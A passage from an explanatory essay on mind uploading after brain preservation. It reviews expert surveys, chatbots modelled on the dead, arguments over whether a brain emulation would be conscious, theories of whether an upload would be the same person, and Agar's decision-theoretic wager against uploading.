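The same three researchers surveyed 334 US doctors through a paid online panel for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). The doctors had to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with biopsies showing a brain intact down to its synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that enough memory and personality remained for revival to be possible one day. This estimate assumes a quality of preservation that nobody has yet shown in a human. Doctors also aren't specialists in how memory works, and the few who knew more about preservation tended to give higher estimates. This could be because learning about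 preservation makes people more hopeful, or because hopeful people are more likely to read about it.

The doctors' views on procedure may matter more than the odds they gave. Of those surveyed, 44.3% thought it should be legal to start preservation once a patient is unconscious from assisted-dying drugs but before the heart stops, and 28.8% thought it should not. Legalizing this would remove the delay between the heart stopping and preservation starting, and Song's animal results suggest that this would improve quality more than any other single change.

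### The odds that practitioners give

McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work in preservation to take their survey, and 22 responded. These are the people with the most reason to be optimistic, and some depend on the field for a living. Several of the researchers do too, including McKenzie, who works for a preservation organisation, and Emil Kendziorra, who co-authored all three surveys and runs a company that sells preservation.

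Even so, the group was fairly gloomy about anyone who died within the next month. They estimated the chance that each problem would, by itself, destroy the information needed for revival. The averages were:

| Problem | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Preservation inadequate even in ideal conditions | 38% |
| Death too far from the provider | 36% |
| Procedure badly carried out | 35% |
| Death not noticed soon enough | 34% |
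| Organisation fails during storage | 33% |
| Human extinction during storage | 32% |
| Nobody ever develops a revival method | 26% |

Multiplying these estimates together would be a mistake because they aren't independent. A person who thinks revival is hard will rate most of them high. But the first row alone limits the average chance of success to about 62% for someone whose death goes exactly to plan. The storage risks also grow with time, and the median neuroscientist expected the first human emulation around 2125, which would mean about a century in storage.

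Practitioners gave an average probability of 62% that whole brain emulation would ever be technically able to revive any people preserved by 2025. This is a weak claim, since reviving just one of several hundred preserved people would make it true. When asked what would count as good preservation, 17 of 21 said that traceable connections in enough samples would make them over 95% confident that the memories were there. The other four said that no such indirect measure could convince them. One wanted experiments showing that preserved connections go together with preserved memories in a mammal's brain, which seems the right demand, but nobody has done them.

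### Copies from personal records

One practitioner asked whether cloning a dead person from a cell sample and giving the clone detailed records of that person's life might count as bringing the person back. McKenzie and colleagues answered that this is not the purpose of preservation. Other people are trying something similar with personal records but no clone.

Kurzweil and his daughter Amy built a chatbot that replied with sentences from his father's letters, lectures and essays. After Eugenia Kuyda's friend Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, she trained a program on thousands of his text messages, and some of his friends found it uncannily like him. HereAfter AI interviews people while they are alive and later answers their relatives' questions by playing the relevant recordings. Other companies sell "digital twins", chatbots that answer on behalf of a living expert or celebrity.

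Newer systems usually give a person's records to a general language model and instruct it to answer as that person. Like the diary-trained model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, it fills gaps in the records with invented details, and a relative usually can't tell which details are invented.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues measured how well this works in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and lives, as that person would. The participants also took the survey themselves, then retook it two weeks later. They matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time and the model matched them 69% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants were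 at repeating their own answers.

The score is impressive, but much of it has little to do with the individual. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71%, and two hours of conversation added 14 points. The test used questions with fixed answers, mostly about opinions, so an agent could score 100% without knowing the name of the participant's first teacher.

More fundamentally, many different minds could have left the same record, as with the diary. Suppose two women gave word-for-word identical interviews, but only one of them remembers a theft, which she has never told anyone about. The researchers would build the same agent for both. If asked about the theft, the agent would be wrong about at least one of them, however good the model was.

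Zheng and Meister estimate that deliberate behaviour produces 10 bits of information per second. At that rate, a person awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years would produce about 2 gigabytes. Recording just one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 12,500 gigabytes. By this rough calculation, even a perfect record of everything someone ever chose to say or do would be about 6,000 times too small to determine the state of their synapses.

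Supporters reply that a copy doesn't need every synapse. Much of the brain's wiring is probably common to everyone or irrelevant to who a person is, and a model trained on millions of other people already supplies a good deal of it. Each additional letter or recording rules out some of the remaining candidate minds, so enough data might leave only ones that friends could not tell apart. This is a reasonable argument about behaviour, and better models will probably narrow the gap. But Park's results suggest that further gains get harder. When the researchers discarded four-fifths of each transcript, the score fell only from 85% to 79%, so five times as much conversation had added six points. Years of private messages might reveal more per hour than an interview does, but no record, however long, can reveal a memory that never affected anything in it.

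Personal records might be more useful alongside a preserved brain. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked the neuroscientists what they might need besides a snapshot of the brain to read out a memory, 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. So someone who pays to have their brain preserved should probably leave a diary as well.

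## Whether an emulated brain would be conscious

Suppose a woman preserved her brain and left a diary, someone later scanned the brain, and a computer now runs an emulation that remembers her life and behaves exactly as she would have. Claim 4 is that the emulation is conscious, meaning that there is "something it is like" to be it, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. If it isn't conscious, her family can still enjoy its company, but she has gained nothing.

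Chalmers could leave this question out of his argument for an intelligence explosion, but people who hope to survive as software can't.

Most people who expect an emulated brain to be conscious are functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised and works, whatever its material. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the relevant organisation is a computation, so any machine that performs it has the mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that most computer scientists probably hold the narrower view, and attributes much of the confusion in this debate to people conflating the two. The claim that an emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious depends on the narrower view, which requires extra premises, including that a computer could in principle compute whatever a brain does.

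### Replacing neurons one by one

One of the best-known arguments for functionalism comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The argument starts from the opposite view and tries to make it look unbelievable:

1. Assume that a silicon copy of a conscious person could have the same organisation, down to the level of neurons, and feel nothing.
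2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. They replace its neighbour, and continue until no neurons remain. Each chip does its neuron's job, so the person's behaviour never changes.
3. The person had vivid experiences at the start, and the copy at the end has none. Experience must therefore either vanish suddenly at some step or fade.
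4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, would switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has jumps like that.
5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who saw tepid pink at a basketball game while sincerely praising the bright red uniforms. Joe would be rational, attentive and wrong about nearly everything he felt.
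6. Rational conscious beings aren't wrong about their own experience on that scale, so the starting assumption is probably false.

This shows at most that the copy would feel something. To argue that it would feel the same things, Chalmers supposes that the copy sees blue where the person sees red. If surgeons replace the brain in ten equal stages, at least one stage must change the person's experience noticeably. They install that stage's silicon circuit in the person's head as a backup, with a switch to change between it and the living tissue. Each flip makes an apple that looked red look blue, or the reverse. The person never remarks on it, because the organisation is the same whichever circuit is in use. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

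An emulation simulates neurons in software instead of replacing them with chips, so the argument needs another step to cover it. Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny clerk, then combining the clerks' jobs until a single clerk updates the whole brain using written records. If the organisation survives every stage, the system as a whole has the person's experiences, though the clerk doesn't. A processor that updates billions of simulated neurons does the same job as the clerk. Many people find it absurd that a heap of paper could be conscious. Chalmers answers a similar objection, about a brain whose parts are the population of China, by noting that a mass of neurons would seem just as unlikely to feel anything if we didn't already know that it did.

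The conclusion applies only to true functional duplicates. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the conclusion could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to achieve the required organisation.

### Objections to the replacement argument

Searle accepts that experience might fade but denies that the patient would be mistaken about it. He imagines a patient who realises with horror that he is going blind, and then hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not produce this horror, because the surviving neurons are firing exactly as they would in a healthy person enjoying a basketball game. This seems a good reply, since Searle's case requires the patient to have beliefs that correspond to nothing happening in his brain.

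The philosopher Ned Block rejects the premise that a rational person would notice their experience changing. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reports Block's complaint that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material the brain is made of, it will change as the material changes, but the person need not experience the change. Chalmers would say that people who miss such changes are distracted or, like patients who deny their own blindness, have impaired reasoning. But he counts Joe as unimpaired because Joe functions normally, and Block argues that functioning normally may not be enough to ensure that Joe would notice.

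Joe's testimony is also a weak foundation because someone who doubts an all-silicon being's claim to be conscious has no obvious reason to trust a half-silicon one. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise think it reasonable to doubt what people would report partway through the replacement.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Block all deny that a chip could do a neuron's job. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it drifts through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. A neuron's membrane also has tens of thousands of ion channels with different chemical sensitivities, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. Some spikes seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection and replied that the principle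 about duplicates stands even if no silicon duplicate is possible. That is true, but the principle would then give planners an argument only about a machine that nobody can build.

An emulation avoids part of this difficulty because it can simulate nitric oxide numerically instead of detecting the real gas. The remaining dispute is whether calculating what a brain does amounts to doing it.

### Simulating a mind and causing one

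In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them, so Searle concludes that following formal rules is not enough for understanding. A computer simulating a brain also follows formal rules, so on his view it need not have a mind, just as a simulated storm need not contain water.

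Seth argues that a simulation is guaranteed to produce the thing it simulates only if computation is enough to produce that thing. Computation isn't enough for digestion, which needs food, or for rain: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." The objection that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person assumes that simulated people feel things.

Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that calling a machine a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious, because it can be a simulation from an observer's point of view and still have the same internal causal organisation as the brain. To check this, someone would intervene on each part of the brain and on the corresponding part of the machine, and see whether the effects matched throughout. A connectome stored in a file fails this test because nothing happens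 in it. A film of brain activity fails because changing one frame doesn't affect the next. A giant table listing the right response to every input also fails if its internal causal organisation differs from the brain's.

Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this organisation, two systems with the same organisation have the same consciousness. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The difficult part is the premise, which Searle rejects. Their main achievement is that critics now have to say which feature of the brain the machine lacks.

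An emulation might reproduce a brain's organisation only approximately. If d is the difference in organisation between brain and machine, and experience changes smoothly with organisation, the difference in experience is at most L × d, where L measures how sensitive experience is to differences in organisation. Nobody knows L, but LSD suggests that it could be high for some kinds of error, since a tiny dose makes a small chemical change and a large change in experience.

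According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others developed, consciousness depends on how far a system's physical parts constrain one another as a whole, and an emulation would not reproduce this mutual constraint. If two neurons excite each other, an emulation represents them as two numbers in memory, which a processor reads, updates and writes back. The numbers change just as the neurons would, but neither memory cell acts directly on the other. According to Kanai and Ma, Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that an ordinary computer could reproduce another system's function perfectly and still not have its experiences.

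Kanai and Ma question two of IIT's assumptions. IIT's supporters treat the computer's physical components as the units of analysis, but combinations of components might better capture the system's own organisation. IIT also has an exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious at only one level of detail. Without it, an emulation might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whether or not it was conscious at the level of its transistors. The postulate is unproven, though Kanai and Ma don't claim that it is false.

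If IIT is right, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the hardware. The same emulation might be conscious on a machine whose physical parts influence one another as neurons do, but not on ordinary processors. The roughly 20,000 graphics processors estimated to be needed for a human emulation might then run it without making it conscious.

### Whether consciousness needs life

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument starts from perception. The brain predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they fail, and Seth thinks conscious experiences are these predictions. Predictions about the outside world produce sights and sounds, while predictions about the body's internal state produce emotions and mainly serve to regulate the body and keep it alive.

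Regulation extends down to single cells, which, unlike computers, continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries. Seth concludes that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of, and that conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more life-like. He also argues from energy use, drawing on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". The same program can run on any digital computer because these machines constantly correct errors, which uses power. Brains use so little power that they probably don't work this way, so their computations may be inseparable from their tissue.

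These are good reasons to doubt that engineers could easily move a mind into a machine, but weaker reasons to think that a faithful emulation would feel nothing. An emulator could model the body, the metabolism and the protective spikes, and the emulated emotions would regulate that emulated body. Seth would answer that nothing is at stake for an emulated cell, because it isn't really keeping itself in existence. He may be right, but the evidence that emotions evolved to regulate living bodies doesn't establish this further premise. Seth says that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

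Pober and Schwitzgebel argue against tying consciousness to the biology found on Earth. Schwitzgebel's university, UC Riverside (2026), publicised the work on 10 June and noted that it leaves open the possibility of conscious AI, though perhaps not in its current form. The argument has three premises:

1. The observable universe has contained or will contain at least a thousand species with complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals. This needs only one technological civilisation per billion galaxies, far below the median estimate in a survey of scientists.
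2. These species have substantially different chemistries.
3. Some of the species with different chemistries are conscious, because it would be a suspicious stroke of luck if only creatures made like humans were.

A sceptic can reply that our being conscious isn't a matter of luck, since only conscious beings can wonder why they are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel have another argument that avoids this reply. They think a line between conscious and unconscious species should match some important difference in what the species can do, and a difference in chemistry need not produce such a difference.

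Even if the argument works, it does little to show that an uploaded brain would be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober reject the neuron replacement argument because they agree with Cao and others that a chip probably can't duplicate a neuron. They also grant that humanlike consciousness might require something very like a human brain. An alien with a different chemistry could have a rich inner life, but a person paying for an upload wants a human one. The aliens aren't silicon computers either, and the chemists Schwitzgebel and Pober cite think life with a silicon backbone is almost certainly impossible. Pober assumes that present computer chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to rule them out.

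### An emulation that thinks but does not feel

Piccinini (2018), in *Non-Computational Functionalism*, agrees with functionalists that consciousness is part of how the brain is organised, but denies that computation alone is enough for it. He accepts that thinking is probably computation, because it depends on the frequency and timing of neural spikes, which other materials could reproduce. He holds that consciousness is a large-scale physical state that certain mechanisms produce, and that another kind of machine might have it if it had the right causal powers. An emulation could therefore reason and remember as the dead person did without feeling anything. Piccinini considers mind uploading a myth partly for this reason, and he also doubts that anyone will build a realistic enough simulation of a human brain.

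A weakness in Piccinini's argument is that he doesn't know which physical state consciousness might require. He has shown that functionalism leaves room for a missing ingredient, but not that there is one. Without a candidate, neither an engineer nor a customer could tell whether a given machine had the ingredient.

Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that whether an emulated brain would be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is true. On the global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious if it is available to many other processes, such as speech and reasoning. On higher-order thought theory, it is conscious if the mind has a thought about it. An emulation could meet either condition. On the biological theory, which Block defends, consciousness requires the right neural hardware.

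Block's evidence for the biological theory includes an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can name only three or four letters in total, but if a cue then picks out a row, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve, so being conscious of something can't be the same as being able to report it. Other researchers dispute this inference. Even if Block is right, the result counts against the global workspace theory more than against emulation, because a detailed emulation would copy the visual processing of all twelve letters, including the ones people couldn't name.

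Mandelbaum's other objection is that a wiring diagram leaves out the brain's chemistry. Antidepressants change people's moods without rewiring their brains, so defenders of emulation must either accept the biological theory or hold that the important organisation lies below the level of neurons, perhaps in individual molecules, which would make emulation much harder. The economist Robin Hanson replied, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* on Overcoming Bias, that two of the paper's three main claims were true but long known and that the third was false.

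The objection is strong against plans to upload a connectome alone. Emulation researchers now expect to need molecular detail as well, so for them the objection mainly increases the resources required, which still matters to a planner. The forum post *Is the mind a program?* distinguishes the claim that a simulation of arbitrarily high fidelity would be conscious from the claim that a coarser simulation, running at normal speed on a computer that fits on Earth, would be. Most philosophical arguments are about the first claim, but an upload customer needs something like the second.

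Mandelbaum also suggests that an upload without feelings might have no desires, and perhaps no beliefs either, since beliefs work together with desires to produce action. Such an upload would compute without acting, and nobody would understand its computations. That can't happen to a perfect functional emulation, which by definition behaves as the original person would. But normal behavior may be a test for feelings, because if people can't act normally without them, an emulation that acts normally probably has them.

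### What evidence could settle it

Surgeons might one day carry out part of Chalmers's thought experiment by replacing a patch of someone's visual cortex with chips, but they would learn little about whether the chips preserved conscious experience. If the patient reported a change, the chips would not be functional duplicates of the neurons they replaced, and the argument would not apply. If the patient reported no change, functionalists would take this as support for their view, but Block would have predicted the same report. Trying it on oneself would not help, because the experimenter would make the same judgement whether or not the experience had changed.

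Another approach is to measure how much biological detail the brain's activity depends on. Seth describes measures of causal closure, which test whether a higher-level description of a system determines what it does as fully as a more detailed one. Engineers build computers to have this property, which is why programmers can ignore individual transistors. If spike patterns in animal brains were nearly closed, a neuron-level emulation would lose little; otherwise, Cao's doubts would look stronger. Neuroscientists could start this work long before anyone emulates a human, but it would not show whether functioning is enough for experience.

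Experiments on human consciousness have a similar limit, because every subject has a living human brain. They can show which brain processes accompany experience, but not whether the same processes would produce it in another material. Saad adds in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that it isn't clear which link between biology and consciousness the evidence would need to address.

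Asking the emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question. The engineers built it to do what the woman would have done, and she would have said yes, so it would say yes whether or not it felt anything.

An emulation's claim to be conscious is still better evidence than a chatbot's. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that sophisticated behaviour is no longer a reason to assume a system is conscious if designers built it to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. This applies well to a program that copies the woman's letters, but less clearly to an emulation, which says it is conscious because it reproduces the processes that made her say so. A commenter in an online discussion of *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* argues that the brain and its emulation would form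 the same beliefs about their experience for the same reasons, so it would be a surprising coincidence if only the brain's beliefs were true. The best reply is that this would be no coincidence, because engineers copied the emulation's beliefs from a brain that had the experiences.

Seeing an emulation behave like the original person might do little to change a planner's estimate of whether it is conscious. Suppose the planner starts out thinking that a human emulation has a 50% chance of being conscious. If it would behave like the original whether or not it was conscious, a perfect match leaves the estimate at 50%. Suppose instead that consciousness might depend on some physical process that also affects behaviour, so that an unconscious emulation would be only half as likely as a conscious one to match the original. A perfect match then raises the estimate to 67%.

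The chance of digital immortality therefore depends mostly on the planner's starting estimate that an emulated brain would be conscious. With the other five claims at 80% each, a 90% chance of consciousness gives about a 29% chance of digital immortality, and a 10% chance gives about 3%. A planner can improve the odds a little by choosing hardware that could be conscious under more theories, such as a machine whose parts physically interact as neurons do. Such a machine would satisfy most functionalists and possibly IIT's supporters, though probably not Seth.

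Customers would not find out from experience if they had chosen badly, because if the first uploads felt nothing, they would still praise the procedure and recommend it to others.

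## Whether the upload would be the same person

If the emulation is conscious, it will remember the woman's life and believe that it is the same woman, still alive. Claim 5 is that this belief is true. The claim could be false even if the scan and the software are perfect, because a perfect copy of a person might still be a different person.

To see the copy problem, suppose a terminally ill woman has her brain scanned and the scanner does no harm. She goes home while her upload starts running, and the two can talk on the phone. The next day she dies of her illness. Most people would say that she is dead and that someone who remembers being her is alive. But if the scanner had destroyed her brain, the engineers would have built the same upload from the same measurements, and it is hard to see how destroying her brain could have moved her into the computer.

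A believer in uploading can reply that she lost only a day of memory, much as a sedated patient loses a few hours. Which description is right depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

### What the theories imply

On a biological view, a person is an organism and lasts as long as the organism lives. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that people are material things, and that a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, so if uploading worked, people would be the only material things that could travel as a message. The view that a person is only a brain does not avoid this problem, because a scan copies information from the brain but leaves the brain itself in the skull, intact or ruined.

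Most hopes of surviving as an upload rest on the theory that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The chains have to overlap because memories fade. An old general may remember his first battle but not his childhood, yet he is linked to the boy he was because he still remembered his childhood when he fought that battle. The theory has a narrow version, which requires the same brain to carry the chain, and a wide version, which accepts any causal link, including a scan.

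The wide version faces the copy problem. If engineers made two uploads from one scan, each would be continuous with the woman in exactly the same way. They can't both be her, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people. The usual reply is that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Olson shows that this has odd consequences. Even if the scan did her body no damage, she would die as soon as the upload started, because two people would then be continuous with her. For all anyone knows, Martians could be secretly scanning and copying people now, and their victims would cease to exist without anybody noticing. Defenders could add that she survives such a scan because her body carries on, but then bodily continuity matters, and the theory requires that it doesn't.

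Derek Parfit argued that people should care about psychological connections rather than identity. In his best-known case, a person's two brain hemispheres go on living in separate bodies. If the survival of either half alone would have been good enough, it seems strange to call the survival of both as bad as death. Parfit also concluded that asking which of the two is really the original may be an empty question. On this view, the woman who dies a day after her scan has lost very little.

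Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity keeps the word "survival" but drops the requirement that there be only one survivor. The woman continues as both people, and neither has a better claim than the other. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, compares copying with the splitting of an early embryo into twins, which happens in about one embryo in 200, and answers whether the embryo survives with "Yes, and also no." Branching identity gives a clear answer, but the two branches are not identical to each other, so "identity" no longer has its usual logic. The theory is close to Parfit's view in different words, except that under it the woman can expect to wake up in the computer.

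Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that a mind moving from a brain to a computer would have to vanish from one place and appear in another without passing through the space between, which nothing else we call a person has ever done. They also argue that uploading would leave a gap in the person's existence, and that material things can't have such gaps. Olson says he can't follow their argument that such gaps are impossible, though he suspects for his own reasons that they are.

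| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the brain alive | Gradual replacement of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Death | The original survives and the upload is someone new | Survival while the rest of the body lives |
| Psychological, same brain required | Death | The original survives and the upload is someone new | Possibly survival, if slow enough |
| Psychological, any cause, no branching | Survival | The original ceases to exist | Survival |
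| Parfit | About as good as survival | Both people have what matters | About as good as survival |
| Branching identity | Survival | Survival as two people | Survival |
| No jumps through space | Death | The original survives and the upload is someone new | Unclear, since the jumps become tiny |

### Whether a person could be a pattern

Kurzweil's patternism seems to avoid the copy problem. If a person is a pattern, two uploads are two instances of one person, just as two paperbacks can be copies of the same novel. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, and that the leading theories of identity all assume minds are concrete.

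Olson objects that abstract objects don't do anything. The text of a novel can't fall asleep or change its mind, and people do both. A patternist can retreat to saying that the woman is one particular instance of the pattern, but every physical thing is an instance of some pattern, and this doesn't explain how she could move to another instance. Gubrud, a physicist writing for The New Atlantis, reports the philosopher Patrick Hopkins's charge that transhumanists who talk this way have brought back the soul under another name. That seems a fair criticism of the loose language, but it doesn't apply to Parfit, whose view doesn't require anything to pass from the person to the upload.

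In Olson's second case, the British and Austrian Wittgenstein societies each hold a scan of the philosopher's brain made shortly before his death. The British want a replica to question, because they think the real man has suffered enough, while the Austrians want the real man, to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so on the wide psychological theory, bringing Wittgenstein back is no different from making a duplicate.

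One theory of time removes the puzzle. It holds that people are stretched out in time as they are in space, so that yesterday's woman and today's are different parts of one long object. Two uploads could then share their early parts, like railway lines that run on the same track before they diverge. But on this theory, whether the series of parts from the woman to the upload counts as one person depends partly on how people choose to use the word "person". Olson proposes settling the question by asking what someone would care about. He imagines kidnappers who scan him without harming him and make him choose whether they torture him or the upload. He says that a selfish person would choose without hesitation to have the upload tortured, so the upload lacks whatever makes people care about their own future.

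The test covers only scans that leave the original alive, because someone who will be dead either way has no living body to favour over the upload. Olson replies that what matters can't depend on whether some other person exists, a principle he shares with Parfit. He admits that he isn't very confident and that his reactions to the cases may be mistaken.

### Gradual replacement against scan-and-copy

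Many people who would refuse a scan are more comfortable with replacing neurons one at a time, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, because the patient would never lose a train of thought. Gubrud answers that a person whose brain cells all died in an explosion wouldn't notice anything either, so not noticing is poor evidence of survival.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the preference has no basis. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and end with the same object, a brain made of artificial neurons. Their argument links the two through an imaginary third procedure, in which billions of artificial neurons sit beside the natural ones and take over all at once:

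1. Scan-and-copy differs from instant replacement mainly in distance. The new brain might be metres away instead of microns.
2. No particular distance could plausibly mark the line between life and death, and it makes little sense for a brain built slightly further away to be slightly less the same person.
3. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed.
4. No particular speed could plausibly mark the line either.
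5. So all three procedures preserve the person, or none does.

By their numbers, finishing gradual replacement in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Each artificial neuron would sit at least 10 microns from the one it replaced, so the jumps across 86 billion neurons would total at least 860 kilometres. If jumps are fatal, as Corabi and Schneider suggest, gradual replacement would not avoid this danger, because it involves a small jump for every neuron.

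The argument about distance is convincing, but as Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading* (2015) says, the objection to copying doesn't really rest on physical separation. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* attacks the step about speed, where the argument can fail. A car that gets new parts over many years is still the same car. If a mechanic throws away every part in one day and builds the same model from new ones, the owner has a different car. Speed matters because, when parts are replaced slowly, the car's condition on any day results mostly from parts that already belonged to it. Philosophers call this immanent causation, meaning that a thing causes its own later states.

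Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. Once the process is running steadily, 97% of the parts are old if one is replaced per unit, 85% if five are, and 70% if ten are. If all the parts are replaced at once, none are old, and Weber thinks the original is gone. The same would be true of a brain scanned and rebuilt elsewhere. He adds that Wiley and Koene were wrong to infer equal survival from identical results, because a perfect duplicate with no causal connection to someone would obviously not be that person.

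Weber's model depends on how long an artificial neuron takes to become an old part. If it takes an hour, the 100-day procedure never has more than about 0.04% new parts, a one-day procedure has up to about 4%, and a procedure shorter than an hour ends with only new parts. If it takes a second, even a one-minute procedure is slow enough. If it takes a year, the 100-day procedure is too fast. No experiment could find the right value, because the finished brain would be the same in every case.

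He accepts that survival may be indeterminate in borderline cases, and points out that ordinary objects have such cases too. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for an exact cut-off, since a heap of sand can differ from a single grain even though no one grain makes the difference. Wiley and Koene say that the comparison fails because everyone agrees that a heap differs from a grain, whereas the dispute here is whether the two ends differ at all. They are right that vagueness can't prove a difference, but they can't prove that there is no difference by pointing to the lack of an exact cut-off.

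Weber has shown that someone can sensibly prefer gradual replacement, which is all he says he set out to do, but he hasn't shown that anyone would survive it. His case also needs the narrow psychological view or a biological view centred on the brain. A person who accepts the wide view has no reason to care about the hardware.

Even if Weber is right, his view offers little to someone who wants digital immortality. Gradual replacement ends with an artificial brain in a mortal body. Turning that brain into a program that engineers can back up and move between data centres would require copying it, and if survival depends on keeping the same hardware, the person would not survive the copying. The person could last only as long as a single machine whose parts technicians replaced slowly. Olson describes a variant in which a computer takes over from the brain piece by piece by radio, so no artificial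 brain is needed, but the patient would face the same problem the first time that computer needed replacing.

### What philosophers and practitioners believe

The 2020 survey of academic philosophers, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, asked whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. Among 1,016 respondents, 27.46% accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.23% accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.80% gave some other answer. These shares exclude 99 people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough, and they add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. About 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of those who answered the uploading question had volunteered for extra questions, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

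These answers don't measure claim 5 on its own, because the question did not ask philosophers to assume that the emulation would be conscious. Some who chose "death" may have doubted that it would be. In the same survey, 67.12% said that the person or system in Searle's Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese. A separate question about a teletransporter, which rebuilds a person from new matter, avoids most of the doubt about consciousness. Of 1,575 respondents, 35.24% chose survival and 40.06% chose death.

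Among philosophers who picked a side, about 34% expected to survive uploading and about 47% expected to survive the teletransporter. A planner with no view of their own could reasonably start near 47% for claim 5, though a vote among philosophers isn't a probability. With the other five claims at 80% each, lowering claim 5 from 80% to 47% reduces the chance of digital immortality from about 26% to about 15%.

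People who work in brain preservation are far more hopeful than philosophers. Of the 22 who answered McKenzie and colleagues, 13 mostly or fully expected that an optimal emulation would be a real revival with continuity of experience, and three more leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it wouldn't be. The split was 73% to 23%, almost the reverse of the philosophers' answer on uploading. However, the questions differed, and people who think emulation is death have less reason to enter the field, though some practitioners hope for biological revival instead.

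Believers also disagree about copies. McKenzie and colleagues report that some regard every running copy as a separate person from the start, so that deleting one is killing. Others, including Kenneth Hayworth, think identity depends mainly on memories, so that deleting a copy might be acceptable if its memories survived elsewhere. Two people who are both sure that uploading works could therefore sign very different instructions about their spare copies.

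One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about having survived, while an emulation of a sceptic would wake up unhappy. The upload's own testimony would therefore not be evidence of whether the person had survived, just as it would not be evidence of consciousness.

### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that a rational person should decline to upload. He modelled the argument on Pascal's wager about God and applied it to Searle's doubt that a computer could have a mind, but it works the same way for doubts about identity. If the upload would be someone else, a healthy person who uploads loses the rest of their life. If it would be the same person, they gain something, but perhaps not much, since a society able to upload people would probably also be good at keeping bodies healthy.

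The table quantifies this for a destructive scan, assuming that a healthy person has 40 years left, a dying person has almost none, and an upload runs for 100 good years. The last column is for people who think a successor with their memories is worth something even if it is someone else, and who count each of its years as 30% of one of their own.

| Choice | The upload is the same person | The upload is someone else | The upload is someone else, but a valued successor |
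|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person uploads now | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Healthy person never uploads | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Healthy person waits and uploads when dying | 140 | 40 | 70 |
| Dying person uploads | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Dying person declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A healthy person who must choose between uploading now and never should upload only if they think there is more than a 40% chance that the upload would be them. If medicine doubled their remaining life to 80 years, the threshold would be 80%, which is Agar's point about healthy bodies. At 47%, uploading is therefore slightly better on the original figures but clearly worse if medicine improves.

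A person could also wait and upload later. Waiting is at least as good as never uploading in every column, and better than uploading now in every column if the person is scanned before they die. The risk is a sudden death far from a scanner. With a 47% chance that the upload is the same person, that risk would have to exceed about 85% before it was worth uploading early. If the digital life lasted 10,000 years instead of 100, a risk of less than 1% would be enough, so people who expect a very long digital life have the most reason to upload early.

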